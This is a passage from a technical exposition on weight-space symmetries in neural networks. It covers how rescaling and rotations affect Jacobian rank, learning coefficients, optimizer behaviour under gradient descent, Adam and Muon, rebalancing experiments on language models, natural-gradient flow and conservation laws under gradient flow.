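To measure how common these effects are, Grigsby and colleagues drew 5,000 random initializations for each of several small architectures. For each network, they computed the rank of J on a large sample of random inputs and compared it with the maximum that rescaling allows. The table shows the share of networks that reached this maximum. Depth counts layers of weights, and the input dimension equals the hidden width.

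| Width | Depth 4 | Depth 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25% | 1% |
| 10 | 48% | 3% |
| 15 | 66% | 5% |

The rank on a finite sample can only underestimate the true value, so the share of networks that reach the maximum could be somewhat higher than measured. Still, nearly all of these networks with six layers fell short of it. Greater width raised this share only when the input dimension grew too. With the input dimension fixed at 5, the share fell slightly as the hidden layers widened.

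In the architectures where many networks reached the maximum dimension, the others tended to fall short by multiples of the width. A dead unit should reduce the dimension by twice the width, and a pair of units that are never on together should reduce it by one, so Grigsby and colleagues suspect that the other two mechanisms cause the shortfall. The experiment covers only initial weights, and its networks are far narrower than practical ones.

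Nevertheless, *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters* proves that every deep ReLU architecture with layers at least two units wide has regular settings, meaning weights at which it reaches the maximum rank. For certain three-layer architectures, Gegenfurtner and colleagues give a polynomial-time algorithm that decides whether two settings compute the same function.

### A quotient made of pieces

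When the rank of J varies across the weight space, the quotient is no longer a single smooth space. Dong and Cheng divide the weight space into finitely many smooth pieces, each with constant orbit dimension and constant rank of J. Their proof assumes the group acts properly on the whole weight space. Rotations satisfy this assumption, but rescaling violates it at the origin of the two-weight network.

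In Cheng's network f(x) = ‖Uᵀx‖², where U is a 2 × 2 matrix, two settings of U have the same matrix Q = UUᵀ, and hence the same function, exactly when a rotation or reflection connects them. The quotient is therefore the set of 2 × 2 symmetric matrices with no negative eigenvalue, which forms a solid cone. Matrices of rank 2 fill its three-dimensional interior, those of rank 1 form its two-dimensional surface, and the zero matrix is its tip.

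| Position in the cone | Rank of J | Dimension of the kernel | Dimension of V | Learning coefficient λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interior | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3/2 |
| Surface | 2 | 2 | 1 | 5/4 |
| Tip | 0 | 4 | 0 | 1 |

On the surface, one can choose U so that the units have weights (2, 0) and (0, 0). Moving the dead unit to (0, t) is a horizontal motion. It changes the lower right entry of Q by t², so the direction is invisible at t = 0 even though it leads from the surface into the interior.

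The last column of the table comes from singular learning theory, a branch of Bayesian statistics that Sumio Watanabe developed for models whose data do not determine their parameters. It studies the free energy Fₙ, which measures how poorly a model explains n observations after averaging over its possible weights. Shirodkar (2026), in *Dead Directions*, gives Watanabe's formula. With μ for the multiplicity, it reads

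Fₙ = nLₙ + λ log n − (μ − 1) log log n + a bounded term

Lₙ is the loss per observation at the best weights, and the learning coefficient λ sets the penalty for the model's complexity. In a model whose D parameters are all identifiable, λ = D/2. *Symmetries and Singularities* (2026) therefore describes the local version of λ as a measure of the effective number of parameters.

In the cone example, the growth of the expected loss as the weights move away from a perfect fit determines λ. A direction with quadratic growth contributes 1/2, a direction with fourth-power growth contributes 1/4, and a flat direction contributes nothing. In the interior, the loss grows quadratically in three directions and is flat in the rotation direction, so λ = 3/2. On the surface, moving the dead unit by t changes Q by t² and therefore the squared error by t⁴. The loss grows quadratically in two other directions,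 so λ = 1/2 + 1/2 + 1/4 = 5/4. At the tip, the loss has fourth-power growth in all four directions, so λ = 1. Simpler functions therefore have a smaller λ, although the network has four weights in all three cases.

Graziani (2026), in *A note on the learning coefficient of exceptional singularities*, proves that λ for polynomial networks is half the difference between the number of weights and the dimension of the symmetry group, under conditions on all the real weight settings that produce a function. This agrees with the interior value. The formula holds even at some points where the set of functions is singular, so such a singularity does not always lower λ.

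In the two-weight network, λ is 1/2 for every slope, but the zero function has μ = 2 because its fibre consists of two crossing lines. Within the square where both weights lie between −1 and 1, the settings with a slope between −δ and δ cover an area of 4δ(1 + log(1/δ)). The logarithm comes from the extra area near the crossing. For a nonzero slope attained inside the square, the area of settings whose slope is within δ of it is proportional to δ when δ is small.

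Shirodkar relates λ to quantities measurable near a singular point. If the loss grows like t^{2k} along a path, the squared effect of a small step in that direction shrinks like t^{2(k−1)} as the path approaches the point. For the dead unit, k = 2, so the squared effect shrinks like t². The direction is invisible only at the end of the path, but it is barely visible when t is small. So networks close to a singular setting can have nearly invisible directions even if they are technically regular. However, Watanabe's formula describes Bayesian averaging with many observations, and does not establish that gradient descent is biased toward singular weights.

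### Which half of the result needs regularity

Vertical changes stay invisible in all of these cases, but nonzero horizontal changes are guaranteed to be visible only under regularity. For the 784-input ReLU network with nonzero units, the horizontal space has 784,000 dimensions, and at least 724,000 of them (92%) are invisible on the 60,000 training images. Known symmetries therefore identify some directions that cannot affect the predictions to first order, but finding the directions that do affect them requires J.

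## Why equal networks on one orbit learn differently

Two networks on one orbit can learn from the same example at different speeds, but only if the symmetry relating them does not preserve the lengths of weight changes.

### How the tangent kernel changes along an orbit

Under gradient flow, the weights move with velocity −Jᵀr, where r is the gradient of the loss with respect to the predictions. Multiplying by J gives the velocity of the predictions:

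dΦ/dt = −JJᵀr = −Kr

The matrix K = JJᵀ is the tangent kernel. It has one row and one column per recorded output, and its entry for two inputs measures how much an error on one changes the prediction on the other.

Let A again be the matrix that carries small changes at θ to g·θ. Since J(g·θ)A = J(θ),

J(g·θ) = J(θ)A⁻¹

K(g·θ) = J(θ)(AᵀA)⁻¹J(θ)ᵀ

Permutations, sign flips and rotations preserve lengths, so AᵀA is the identity and K is the same at both points. The loss gradient at the new point is the old gradient, permuted, flipped or rotated along with the weights, so a gradient descent step commutes with these symmetries. Two networks that differ by one of these symmetries therefore stay equivalent throughout training. *Exploiting weight-space symmetries for approximating curvature* (Artemev, Xia and colleagues, 2026) gets the gradients at all other points of the orbit by transforming one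 computed gradient, and averages over the orbit to estimate the curvature of the loss.

When rescaling multiplies weight i by sᵢ, it divides that weight's column of J by sᵢ and its contribution to K by sᵢ². In the two-weight network with the single input 1, K = a² + b², which is 5 at (2, 1) and 16.25 at (4, 0.5). The same error therefore moves the prediction 3.25 times as fast at (4, 0.5).

Faster gradient flow does not always mean better training, because real training takes finite steps. The table shows gradient descent with step size 0.1 towards the target 3x, from four starting points that all compute 2x.

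| Start (a, b) | K | Slope after one step | Slope after two steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| (√2, √2) | 4 | 2.42 | 2.71 |
| (2, 1) | 5 | 2.52 | 2.81 |
| (4, 0.5) | 16.25 | 3.65 | 2.55 |
| (8, 0.25) | 64.06 | 8.43 | −24.6 |

The balanced setting (√2, √2) has the smallest K on its orbit, so it learns most slowly under gradient flow but allows the largest steps in gradient descent.

Rescaling a network with only two weights changes a single learning speed, but in wider networks it also changes which errors the network corrects first. For example, a network can compute 2|x| with two ReLU units, one with (a, b) = (2, 1) that responds to positive inputs and one with (2, −1) that responds to negative inputs. For the inputs 1 and −1, K is diagonal and both diagonal entries are 5. Rescaling the positive unit to (4, 0.5) raises its entry to 16.25, so the network now learns positive inputs 3.25 times as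 fast as negative ones.

The general formula for a ReLU unit has two terms. Suppose the unit has incoming weights w and outgoing weight a, and it is on for both x and x′. After multiplying w by c and dividing a by c, the unit contributes

c²(w·x)(w·x′) + c⁻²a²(x·x′)

to their entry in K. The first term comes from training the outgoing weight and the second from training the incoming weights. When c is large, the unit learns mostly by changing how much it contributes to the output, while the direction of w hardly moves. When c is small, the incoming weights do most of the learning.

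### Matrix products and effective learning rates

For a matrix product BA, rescaling can change the direction in which the product moves as well as its speed. Kim gives the formula in *Same Function, Different Gradients*. Multiply B by c and divide A by c, then take one gradient descent step. To first order, the product changes by

−η(c²U + c⁻²V), where U = B∇_A L and V = (∇_B L)A

Here ∇_A L and ∇_B L are the gradients before the rescaling. The factor is c² because the rescaling multiplies both B and the gradient of A by c. In the two-weight network, a corresponds to B and b to A, so U is −4 and V is −1 at (2, 1) for the target 3. With c = 2, the step in the slope is η(16 + 0.25) = 16.25η, which agrees with K.

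If G is the gradient of the loss with respect to the product itself, then U = BBᵀG and V = GAᵀA. The columns of U lie in the column space of B, and the rows of V lie in the row space of A. U and V usually point in different directions, so changing c shifts the step's direction from one towards the other. In LoRA adapters, B usually starts at zero, so U is zero at the start of training and the scale of A alone determines how fast the adapter begins to learn.

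Weights that feed into a normalization layer have a simpler rule. Let w be the incoming weights of a unit before batch normalization, so that only the direction of w affects the output. Write w = ‖w‖u, where u has length 1. Scaling w up by a factor scales its gradient down by the same factor, so

∇L(w) = ∇L(u)/‖w‖

This gradient is at right angles to w. A small step −η∇L(w) therefore turns w, and the resulting change in the direction u is the step divided by ‖w‖:

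change in u ≈ −(η/‖w‖²)∇L(u)

The direction of w follows gradient descent with an effective learning rate of η/‖w‖². With η = 0.1, this rate is 0.004 for w = (3, 4) and 0.001 for w = (6, 8), although the two vectors give the same outputs. Moving along this orbit therefore has the same effect as changing the learning rate. When one matrix is scaled up and another is scaled down to match, no single learning rate can compensate, because one matrix then learns faster and the other more slowly.

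### One step of Adam

Rescaling the weights affects training with Adam, even though Adam divides each weight's gradient by a running estimate of that gradient's size. Kim shows this in *Same Function, Different Trajectory*, using the product ab and the loss (ab)²/2.

The gradient is (1, 1) at (1, 1) and (1/c, c) at (c, 1/c). Adam tracks two running averages per weight, one of the gradient and one of its square, and divides the first by the square root of the second plus a small constant ε. On the first step, with ε = 0, every weight whose gradient is positive simply falls by η. The two products become

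(1 − η)² = 1 − 2η + η²

(c − η)(1/c − η) = 1 − η(c + 1/c) + η²

After one Adam step of size η, the products ab in the two runs differ by η(c + 1/c − 2), which grows without limit as c grows. To stay equivalent to the run from (1, 1), the run from (c, 1/c) would have to move a by cη and b by η/c. Adam moves both by η, which is too little for the enlarged weight a and too much for the shrunken weight b.

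Gradient descent does worse on the same problem, with a gap of η(c² + 1/c² − 2). In every row of the table, η is 0.01 and the product starts at 1, with a target of 0.

| Start | Product after a gradient descent step | Product after an Adam step |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 0.980 | 0.980 |
| (10, 0.1) | 0 | 0.899 |
| (100, 0.01) | −99.0 | 0 |

Two of the rescaled runs happen to hit the target exactly, so moving along an orbit does not always hurt learning. Kim's general formula explains the pattern. Relative to its size, the enlarged matrix moves 1/c² as far under gradient descent and 1/c as far under Adam with ε = 0. The shrunken matrix moves farther by the same factors. Adam's normalization removes one of the two factors of c.

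Kim also derives the conditions under which AdamW keeps the two runs equivalent. The running averages must transform with the gradients. If the symmetry multiplies a weight by s, that weight's learning rate must also be multiplied by s, and its ε and weight-decay coefficient must be divided by s. These conditions are necessary and sufficient for the update formula to commute with the rescaling. Ordinary training violates them because both networks use the same learning rate.

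### Why standard optimizers cannot be equivariant to rescaling

An optimizer is orbit-equivariant if two networks that start on the same orbit stay on a common orbit at every step. Kim proves that no standard optimizer has this property for rescaling. The theorem concerns a pair of matrices A and B that can trade scale, and an update of the form

change in A = −ηΨ(gradient history of A) − ηωA

where ω is the weight-decay coefficient and η and ω are the same for both networks. The crucial restriction is that Ψ depends only on the gradients of A itself. Kim calls such a rule block-local.

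Enlarging A by c shrinks its gradients by c. To stay on the orbit, the update must grow by c, so equivariance requires

Ψ(x/c) = cΨ(x)

for every gradient history x and every c > 0. Smaller gradients would have to produce larger updates. The theorem says that Ψ must be zero everywhere if it also satisfies either of these conditions:

- Ψ is homogeneous of some degree k other than −1, meaning that multiplying all gradients by s > 0 multiplies the update by sᵏ.
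- Ψ stays bounded when the gradients are close to zero.

The proof treats each condition separately. If Ψ has degree k, then Ψ(x/2) equals both 2⁻ᵏΨ(x) and 2Ψ(x), so Ψ(x) = 0 unless k = −1. If the size of Ψ is at most M near zero, then Ψ(x) = Ψ(x/c)/c has size at most M/c for large c. This bound shrinks to zero as c grows, so Ψ(x) = 0.

Gradient descent has degree 1, with or without momentum. AdaGrad, RMSProp and Adam have degree 0 when ε = 0. So do signSGD and Lion, which use only the signs of the entries of a gradient or an average of gradients. Adam and AdamW with positive ε meet the boundedness condition.

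Rules that don't meet these conditions can still be equivariant. Dividing the gradient by its squared length gives degree −1, but the steps then grow without bound as the gradient vanishes, when training should be settling down. Another of Kim's examples multiplies the gradient of A by the squared length of the gradient of B, and vice versa. This rule is smooth and equivariant, but it looks impractical because its step in the two-weight network shrinks with the cube of the error, so training would become very slow near the solution.

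An update can also depend on the size of the weights. If we scale the gradient of A to length 1 and multiply it by the length of A, the size of the step is proportional to the length of A, as equivariance requires. The LARS optimizer uses this idea for whole layers. Because each ReLU unit can be rescaled separately, handling those rescalings would require a separate length for each unit.

### Rotations sort the optimizers differently

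A matrix product also has rotation symmetries, and gradient descent commutes with these rotations, although it does not commute with rescaling. *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (Singh, 2026) classifies optimizers by whether they commute with rotations of the inner basis of a matrix product.

Adam's steps do not rotate with the gradient, as a single gradient row shows. Suppose the row is (1, 1). Adam's first step has size η in both coordinates, so it points along (1, 1). Rotating the basis by 45 degrees turns the gradient into (√2, 0). The original step would rotate to η(√2, 0), but Adam takes a step of η(1, 0). The two differ because Adam scales each coordinate using the square of its gradient, and squaring the entries of a vector does not commute with rotating it. Adam does respect reordering and sign flips, because reordering the entries only reorders their squares and flipping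 their signs leaves the squares unchanged.

Singh proves that a rule using only the current gradient matrix G commutes with these rotations exactly when it has the form H(GGᵀ)G for some matrix-valued function H. Muon, a recent optimizer for matrix-shaped weights, has this form if we ignore its momentum, because it keeps the gradient's singular vectors and sets all the nonzero singular values to 1. Shampoo, which multiplies the gradient on both sides by roots of accumulated gradient products, also commutes with these rotations. Combining Singh's classification with Kim's theorem gives the following table.

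| Optimizer | Permutations and sign flips | Rotations | Rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | Yes | Yes | No |
| Muon, Shampoo | Yes | Yes | No |
| Adam, RMSProp, signSGD, Lion | Yes | No | No |

Muon is in the "No" column for rescaling because its update has degree 0, meaning that multiplying the gradients by a constant does not change the update.

Singh tested the consequences by having each optimizer reconstruct a 40 × 40 matrix of rank 3 from too few measurements to determine it, so many solutions fit perfectly. At their best learning rates, the rotation-equivariant optimizers all came closer to the true matrix than the coordinate-wise ones. Their worst run had a relative error of 0.313, while the best coordinate-wise run had 0.337. Gradually replacing Adam's separate scale for each weight with a single shared scale lowered the error from 0.570 to 0.201.

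Equivariance is only part of the explanation. One coordinate-wise method, signSGD with momentum, recovered the matrix almost perfectly when its learning rate decayed slowly enough, and a rotation-equivariant method that Singh designed had an error of 0.61, worse than Adam's. How fast a method grows small singular values relative to large ones also matters.

The same effect appears in transformers. Singh trained pairs of models that differed only by a rotation inside each attention head, so each pair started as the same function. The pairs stayed together under gradient descent but separated at the first step under Adam, about 10,000 times as far as a pair that differed by random noise of size 10⁻⁷. By the end of training, the products W_QᵀW_K of the two Adam models differed by 56% in relative terms.

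Lau and Su (2026), in *Symmetry-Compatible Principle for Optimizer Design*, propose giving each type of layer an update rule that matches its symmetries. Relabeling the tokens permutes the rows of the matrix that produces a language model's output scores, so the update may treat rows separately but not individual entries. Normalizing each row of the gradient can introduce a shift shared by all rows. This shift does not change the softmax output, so they project it out. They trained dense models in the style of Qwen3-0.6B and Gemma 3 1B, along with two sparse architectures, and reached lower validation loss than with AdamW on the same matrices. The gains were modest for the 0.6B model and larger for the 1B model. They present this as evidence that the principle is useful and do not claim that such optimizers are always better.

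These designs do not solve the rescaling problem. Each matrix's update still depends only on that matrix's gradients, and row normalization has degree 0, so Kim's theorem applies to it.

### What rescaling does to language-model training

To measure the practical effect, Kim multiplied one matrix of each chosen pair in layer ℓ by e^(0.2ℓ) and divided the other by the same factor, which leaves the model's function unchanged. Layers are counted from 0, so the factor is about 100 in the last of the 24 layers. Kim then trained the edited and unedited models with the same hyperparameters on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and compared their perplexity (the exponential of the average loss per token, where lower is better).

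Some edited models were also rebalanced regularly. Rebalancing divides A by √(‖A‖/‖B‖) and multiplies B by the same number, which moves each pair to its balanced representative, where both matrices have the same norm. In the two-weight network, it takes (4, 0.5) to (√2, √2). A softer version makes only part of the correction each time. Making half the correction, measured on a logarithmic scale, takes (4, 0.5) to about (2.38, 0.84). Kim calls the method SAGGS and usually applied it every 50 or 100 steps.

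| Model and optimizer | Seeds | Unedited | Edited | Edited and rebalanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31M, AdamW | 7 | 20.83 | 21.58 | 20.80 |
| 101M, AdamW, query-key pairs only | 7 | 22.88 | 23.28 | 22.90 |
| 101M, Lion | 7 | 24.15 | 58.32 | 23.86 |
| 123.8M, AdamW | 3 | 19.86 | 41.12 | 19.96 |
| 123.8M, AdamW, edited after 10,000 steps | 7 | 20.84 | 24.62 | 20.85 |
| 296.7M, AdamW | 3 | 25.51 | 111.45 | 25.64 |
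| 1.2B, AdamW | 1 | 23.81 | 221.24 | 23.70 |

In the experiment with the edited checkpoint, Kim trained a 123.8M-parameter model normally for 10,000 steps, reset the optimizer and continued from copies of the same weights for another 5,000 steps. The edit changed the validation loss at the restart by less than 0.0001, which is rounding error, but raised the final perplexity by 3.78 ± 0.42 (standard deviation across seeds). Rebalancing brought it back to within 0.02 of the control.

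The table does not establish a trend in damage with model size, because the runs also differ in depth, in length and in which pairs the edit changed. The 296.7M model has 32 layers, so its last factor is almost 500. A 22M model with 12 layers showed no damage. Its perplexity, averaged over three seeds, was 34.39 without the edit and 34.20 with it.

Kim's theorem guarantees that the edited and unedited runs diverge, but not that the edited run ends up worse. In one fine-tuning experiment on GPT-2 small, the edited model ended with a slightly lower loss than the control. Part of the damage in the large runs may come from gradient clipping, which shrinks all gradients by a common factor when their total norm exceeds a threshold. In the 1.2B model, the edit raised the average gradient norm before clipping from 0.68 to 27.8, so clipping at 1.0 also shrank the gradients of weights that the edit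 had not touched.

How much this matters in ordinary training is less clear. If the two matrices in a pair start with equal norms, the edit makes one about 10,000 times as large as the other in the last of 24 layers. In the 101M model without an edit, query and key norms ended up only about 16% apart. Rebalancing the unedited AdamW models in the table changed their perplexity by less than 0.1. The experiments are therefore strong evidence that orbit position can ruin training and good evidence that rebalancing repairs an imposed imbalance, but they give little reason to expect better results from rebalancing a model that nobody has rescaled.

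Rebalancing also hurts performance if the optimizer's state is not rescaled with the weights. In three unedited runs with Lion, full rebalancing raised average perplexity to 30.12, about 6 points above the runs without it, and results varied widely between seeds. Rescaling Lion's momentum along with the weights lowered the average to 24.14.

With AdamW, transforming the optimizer's memory reduces the difference in learning but does not eliminate it. In the 31M model, an edit with a fresh optimizer raised perplexity by 0.277. When Adam's running averages were kept and transformed correctly, perplexity was still 0.058 higher than in a control that also kept its averages. The theory predicts a remaining gap because the learning rates still do not match the new scales.

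Balancing both the weights and the running averages before resuming makes two runs identical. Kim checked this by fine-tuning GPT-2 with 774 million weights, after dividing the query matrices by 8 and multiplying the key matrices by 8. With full balancing at the restart and fresh running averages, the edited and original models made the same predictions at every evaluation. An edited model trained without balancing differed from both in its top prediction at 7.3% of positions after 200 updates.

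However, balancing norms fixes only the scale of each pair. Two models that differ by a rotation inside an attention head can both be balanced and still learn differently under Adam, as Singh's experiment shows.

### Natural-gradient flow gives equal networks equal velocities

Natural-gradient methods avoid the problem by measuring a step by its effect on the predictions, as the quotient gradient of Dong and Cheng does. The horizontal lift u of that gradient satisfies

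(1/n)JᵀJu = Jᵀr

Rearranging gives Jᵀ(r − Ju/n) = 0, so r − Ju/n is at right angles to the image of J, the set of all prediction changes that J can produce. Since Ju/n itself lies in that image, it must be the orthogonal projection Pr of r onto the image. Moving the weights with velocity −u therefore changes the predictions at the rate

dΦ/dt = −nPr

At another point of the orbit, the Jacobian is J(θ)A⁻¹. Multiplying J on the right by an invertible matrix mixes its columns but doesn't change their span, so the image and P are the same all along the orbit. The predictions and r are also the same, so every network on the orbit has the same prediction velocity. Under ordinary gradient flow, by contrast, the velocity −Kr depends on the lengths of the columns of J as well as on their span.

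Dong and Cheng prove that following −u in weight space traces out the gradient flow on the quotient, so two networks that start at regular points of the same orbit stay on a common orbit. In the two-weight network with target 3, the slope at time t is 3 − e⁻ᵗ whether the weights start at (2, 1) or (4, 0.5). The factor that relates the two settings changes, however. The second network's a is twice the first's at the start, but only about 1.83 times as large by the time both networks are close to 3x.

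When the rows of J are linearly independent, P is the identity. For squared error, all training errors then shrink at the same rate, whatever the architecture.

### What practical approximations lose

This invariance is exact for the flow but generally not for finite steps. The shortest natural-gradient step from (2, 1) with η = 1 is (0.2, 0.4), which gives a slope of 2.2 × 1.4 = 3.08. The corresponding step from (4, 0.5) gives 3.008. To first order, both steps bring the slope to 3, but they overshoot by different amounts because the orbits curve differently relative to the steps. The difference between the resulting slopes is second order in η, and with η = 0.1 it is only about 0.0007. Ordinary gradient descent with the same η reaches 2.52 from (2, 1) and 3.65 from (4, 0.5).

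Choosing a different horizontal space H removes even this difference. The inner product of Dong, Gao and colleagues, which rescaling preserves, gives the steps (0.5, 0.25) at (2, 1) and (1, 0.125) at (4, 0.5). Both steps lead to a slope of 3.125. The choice of H affects the predictions after a finite step, though not their velocity.

Adding λ times the identity to JᵀJ makes it invertible but reintroduces a first-order difference between equal networks on one orbit. In the two-weight network, the added term multiplies the prediction velocity by K/(K + λ). For λ = 1, the factor is 0.83 at (2, 1) and 0.94 at (4, 0.5). As λ grows, the method approaches ordinary gradient descent with a small learning rate.

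The larger obstacle is the size of JᵀJ, which has about 1.5 × 10¹⁶ entries for a model with 123.8 million weights, so practical methods approximate it. The approximation that needs the least computation keeps only the diagonal. In the two-weight network with input 1, the diagonal entries are b² and a². If the slope is 1 below the target, dividing the gradient by them gives the step η(1/b, 1/a). With η = 0.1, this step produces a slope of 2.205 from both (2, 1) and (4, 0.5), so rescaling does not affect the diagonal method's result. But the method raises the slope twice as fast as the full method, because it leaves out how the effects of changing a and b add up. It is also not invariant to rotations, since the diagonal of a rotated matrix is not a rotated version of the original diagonal.

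Adam is further from the natural gradient. Its running average of squared gradients resembles a diagonal estimate of the Fisher matrix, but Adam divides by the square root of that average. The square root changes the update's degree in the gradient from −1 to 0. This keeps the steps from exploding as gradients vanish, but the update is no longer equivariant to rescaling.

### Moving along the orbit on purpose

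If training is faster from some points on an orbit than from others, one can move to a faster point before taking the next step. Symmetry teleportation, which Zhao, Dehmamy and colleagues introduced in 2022, does this by applying a symmetry, typically to reach a point with a larger gradient, and then resuming ordinary training.

In the two-weight network with target 3, moving from (2, 1) to (4, 0.5) multiplies the squared length of the gradient by 3.25, and gradient flow then lowers the loss 3.25 times as fast. The orbit has no steepest point, because a² + b² grows without limit as the weights become more unequal. With a finite step size, however, moving too far along the orbit harms training, as the run from (8, 0.25) in the first table shows.

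For a given step size, we can solve for the best point. After one gradient descent step with η = 0.1, the slope is

2 + 0.1(a² + b²) + 0.02

This equals 3 when a² + b² = 9.8, which on this orbit happens at (a, b) ≈ (3.06, 0.65) and (0.65, 3.06). One step from either point reaches the target, while one step from (2, 1) reaches 2.52. The calculation uses the target and the formula for the whole network, so in a large model one would have to search for a good point instead. The search would take extra computation, and a point that is good for one step may be bad for later ones.

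Balancing moves to the point on the orbit with the smallest K, where large steps are safest, while teleportation accepts a larger K to make faster progress. Rotations and permutations leave both K and the length of the gradient unchanged, so neither method can use them to change the speed of gradient descent. Under exact natural-gradient flow, teleportation has no effect on the predictions, because their velocity is the same at every point on the orbit.

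## What gradient flow conserves and when predictions evolve on their own

Under gradient flow, the weights always move at right angles to the orbit. In the two-weight network, this keeps them on a single curve. The loss gradient is always a multiple of (b, a), so a changes at rate −rb and b at rate −ra for some number r that depends on the data. Therefore

d/dt (a² − b²) = 2a(−rb) − 2b(−ra) = 0

Gradient flow keeps the difference a² − b² at its starting value, whatever the data and the loss. This difference is 3 at (2, 1), 15.75 at (4, 0.5) and 0 at (√2, √2). The curves on which it is constant are hyperbolas that cross the orbits at right angles. When both weights are positive, each of these curves crosses each orbit exactly once.

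*Abide by the Law and Follow the Flow* (Marcotte, Gribonval and Peyré, 2023) defines a conservation law as a function h of the weights that stays constant under gradient flow for every dataset and every starting point. Requiring this for every dataset excludes quantities that stay constant only on particular data. For example, if one pixel is black in every training image, the weights attached to it never move, but other images would move them. A smooth h is a conservation law exactly when its gradient is perpendicular to every possible loss gradient. If the network's output depends on two weights a and b only through their product ab, every loss gradient is a multiple of (b, a), so h = a² − b² is conserved because (2a, −2b)·(b, a) = 0.

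### Deriving the laws

The gradient of a² − b² is −2 times the orbit's tangent (−a, b), which suggests a general method. Suppose the tangent vectors v(θ) that a symmetry produces are the gradient of some function h. Then

dh/dt = v·(−∇L) = 0

because the loss gradient is perpendicular to the orbit.

For a ReLU unit with incoming weights w and outgoing weight a, the tangent vector (−a, w) is the gradient of ½(‖w‖² − a²), so ‖w‖² − a² stays constant under gradient flow. A bias counts as an incoming weight, and if the unit has several outgoing weights, a² becomes the sum of their squares. If the activation has degree p, the constant is ‖w‖² − pa². For a = 5 and w = (3, 4), the constant is 0 with ReLU and −25 with squared ReLU.

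For a unit before batch normalization, the tangent vector is w itself, so ‖w‖² stays constant. The effective learning rate η/‖w‖² would then never change. For a softmax of Wx, the sum of each column of W stays constant.

Two linear layers conserve a whole matrix. Let G₁ and G₂ be the loss gradients with respect to W₁ and W₂. Under gradient flow,

d/dt (W₁W₁ᵀ − W₂ᵀW₂) = −(G₁W₁ᵀ + W₁G₁ᵀ) + (W₂ᵀG₂ + G₂ᵀW₂)

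The gradient is orthogonal to the orbit, so W₂ᵀG₂ = G₁W₁ᵀ. The terms in the time derivative of W₁W₁ᵀ − W₂ᵀW₂ therefore cancel, and the matrix stays constant. Its diagonal entries are the differences of squared norms that are also conserved for ReLU units. Its off-diagonal entries stay constant only because linear layers allow mixing between units.

In a deeper linear network, every pair of neighboring layers has its own constant matrix. *Gradient Flow Equations for Deep Linear Neural Networks* (2025) puts all the layers into one large matrix and obtains these constants as diagonal blocks of that matrix's commutator with its transpose.

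All these quantities are exactly constant only under gradient flow. Finite steps and weight decay change them.

### Symmetries without a conserved quantity

The method fails when the tangent vectors are not the gradient of any function. For a matrix product BA, the tangent vectors are (−BM, MA). If M is symmetric, they are the gradient of ½tr(M(AAᵀ − BᵀB)), and the method recovers the conserved matrix AAᵀ − BᵀB. If M is antisymmetric, the symmetry rotates the hidden units, and no such function exists. Nguyen and Montúfar work through an example with two layers of 2 × 2 matrices, which has four independent symmetry directions but only three independent conserved quantities.

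Kunin and colleagues proved that θ·v(θ) stays constant if the symmetry meets an additional condition. In the two-weight network, θ·v is (a, b)·(−a, b) = b² − a², as expected. Rotations also meet the condition, but they move every point at right angles to θ, so θ·v is zero everywhere and its conservation gives no information.

Without a conserved quantity, the weights can move along the orbit even though their velocity never points along it. Cheng's network f(x) = ‖Uᵀx‖² shows how. Its orbits consist of the matrices UR for orthogonal R, and its loss gradient is 2GU, where G is the symmetric matrix of derivatives of the loss with respect to Q = UUᵀ. Start with U equal to the identity, so that f(x) = x₁² + x₂², and train with three losses in turn, each linear in Q. On each leg G is constant, so the flow multiplies U on the left by a symmetric matrix:

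- On the first leg, it doubles the first coordinate and halves the second.
- On the second leg, it doubles lengths along the diagonal (1, 1) and halves them along (1, −1).
- On the third leg, it multiplies by the symmetric matrix that brings Q back to the identity.

The network computes its original function again, but U is now a rotation by 19.8 degrees. The path was horizontal at every instant but ended at a different point of the same orbit, so no surface that crosses each orbit once could contain the path. This cannot happen in the two-weight network. With positive weights, any horizontal path that starts at (2, 1) and returns to slope 2 also returns to (2, 1).

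The difference comes from how horizontal directions at neighboring points fit together. If we follow a vector field X for a short time ε, then a second field Y, then go back along X and back along Y, we usually miss the starting point by about ε² times a vector called the Lie bracket of X and Y. If the brackets of loss gradients are always combinations of loss gradients, the horizontal directions fit together into surfaces, and each run stays on one of them. Otherwise, the brackets make additional directions reachable.

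Nguyen and Montúfar count the symmetries and conservation laws. At a given point, let r be the dimension of the span of all possible loss gradients, and let r̄ be the dimension after adding all their brackets. Where r and r̄ are constant, there are locally D − r independent symmetries of the loss and D − r̄ independent conservation laws. The two-weight network has D = 2 and r = r̄ = 1, so it has one of each. Cheng's network with a 2 × 2 matrix has D = 4, r = 3 and r̄ = 4, so it has one symmetry and no conservation law. Every conservation law h also yields a symmetry, because moving the weights along ∇h leaves the loss unchanged.

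### Laws in current architectures

*Conservation Laws for Modern Neural Architectures* (Tran, Bui et al., 2026) determines which quantities gradient flow conserves in the main parts of a transformer. A feed-forward layer with GELU conserves only constant functions. A SwiGLU layer has one conservation law per hidden unit, which comes from rescaling the unit's linear path, and none of these laws involves the gate weights.

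For each attention head, gradient flow conserves one matrix for the queries and keys and another for the values and outputs. Rotary embeddings reduce the query-key matrix to one conserved number per plane of rotation, the squared norm of that plane's query weights minus that of its key weights. The remaining symmetry in each plane is multiplication by a complex number, and only that number's magnitude, not its angle, gives a conservation law.

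| Component | Symmetry dimensions | Independent laws | Conserved quantity |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU unit | 1 | 1 | ‖w‖² − a² |
| Unit before batch normalization | 1 | 1 | ‖w‖² |
| Softmax of Wx, n inputs | n | n | Column sums of W |
| Two linear layers, h units between them | h² | h(h + 1)/2 | W₁W₁ᵀ − W₂ᵀW₂ |
| Queries and keys, head size 64 | 4,096 | 2,080 | W_QW_Qᵀ − W_KW_Kᵀ |
| The same with RoPE | 64 | 32 | One norm difference per plane |
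| SwiGLU unit | 1 | 1 | Norm difference on the linear path |
| GELU unit | 0 | 0 | None |

The counts for matrix products assume typical weights and an inner dimension no larger than either outer one. Nguyen and Montúfar find a missing step in Tran and colleagues' proof that multi-head attention has no other conservation laws. They give their own proof, which also covers grouped-query attention. For each group, gradient flow conserves the sum of the squared query matrices minus the square of the shared key matrix.

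Discrete symmetries give no conserved quantities, but they confine some training runs. If two tanh units start with identical weights, they receive identical gradients and stay identical, so the network behaves like a narrower one throughout training. Zhao, Luo and Zhang (2025), in *Architecture Induces Structural Invariant Manifolds of Neural Network Training Dynamics*, study sets of weights that gradient flow cannot leave, whatever the data or loss. They prove that for generic networks with one hidden layer and a smooth non-polynomial activation, all such sets come from symmetries.

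### An equation for the slope alone
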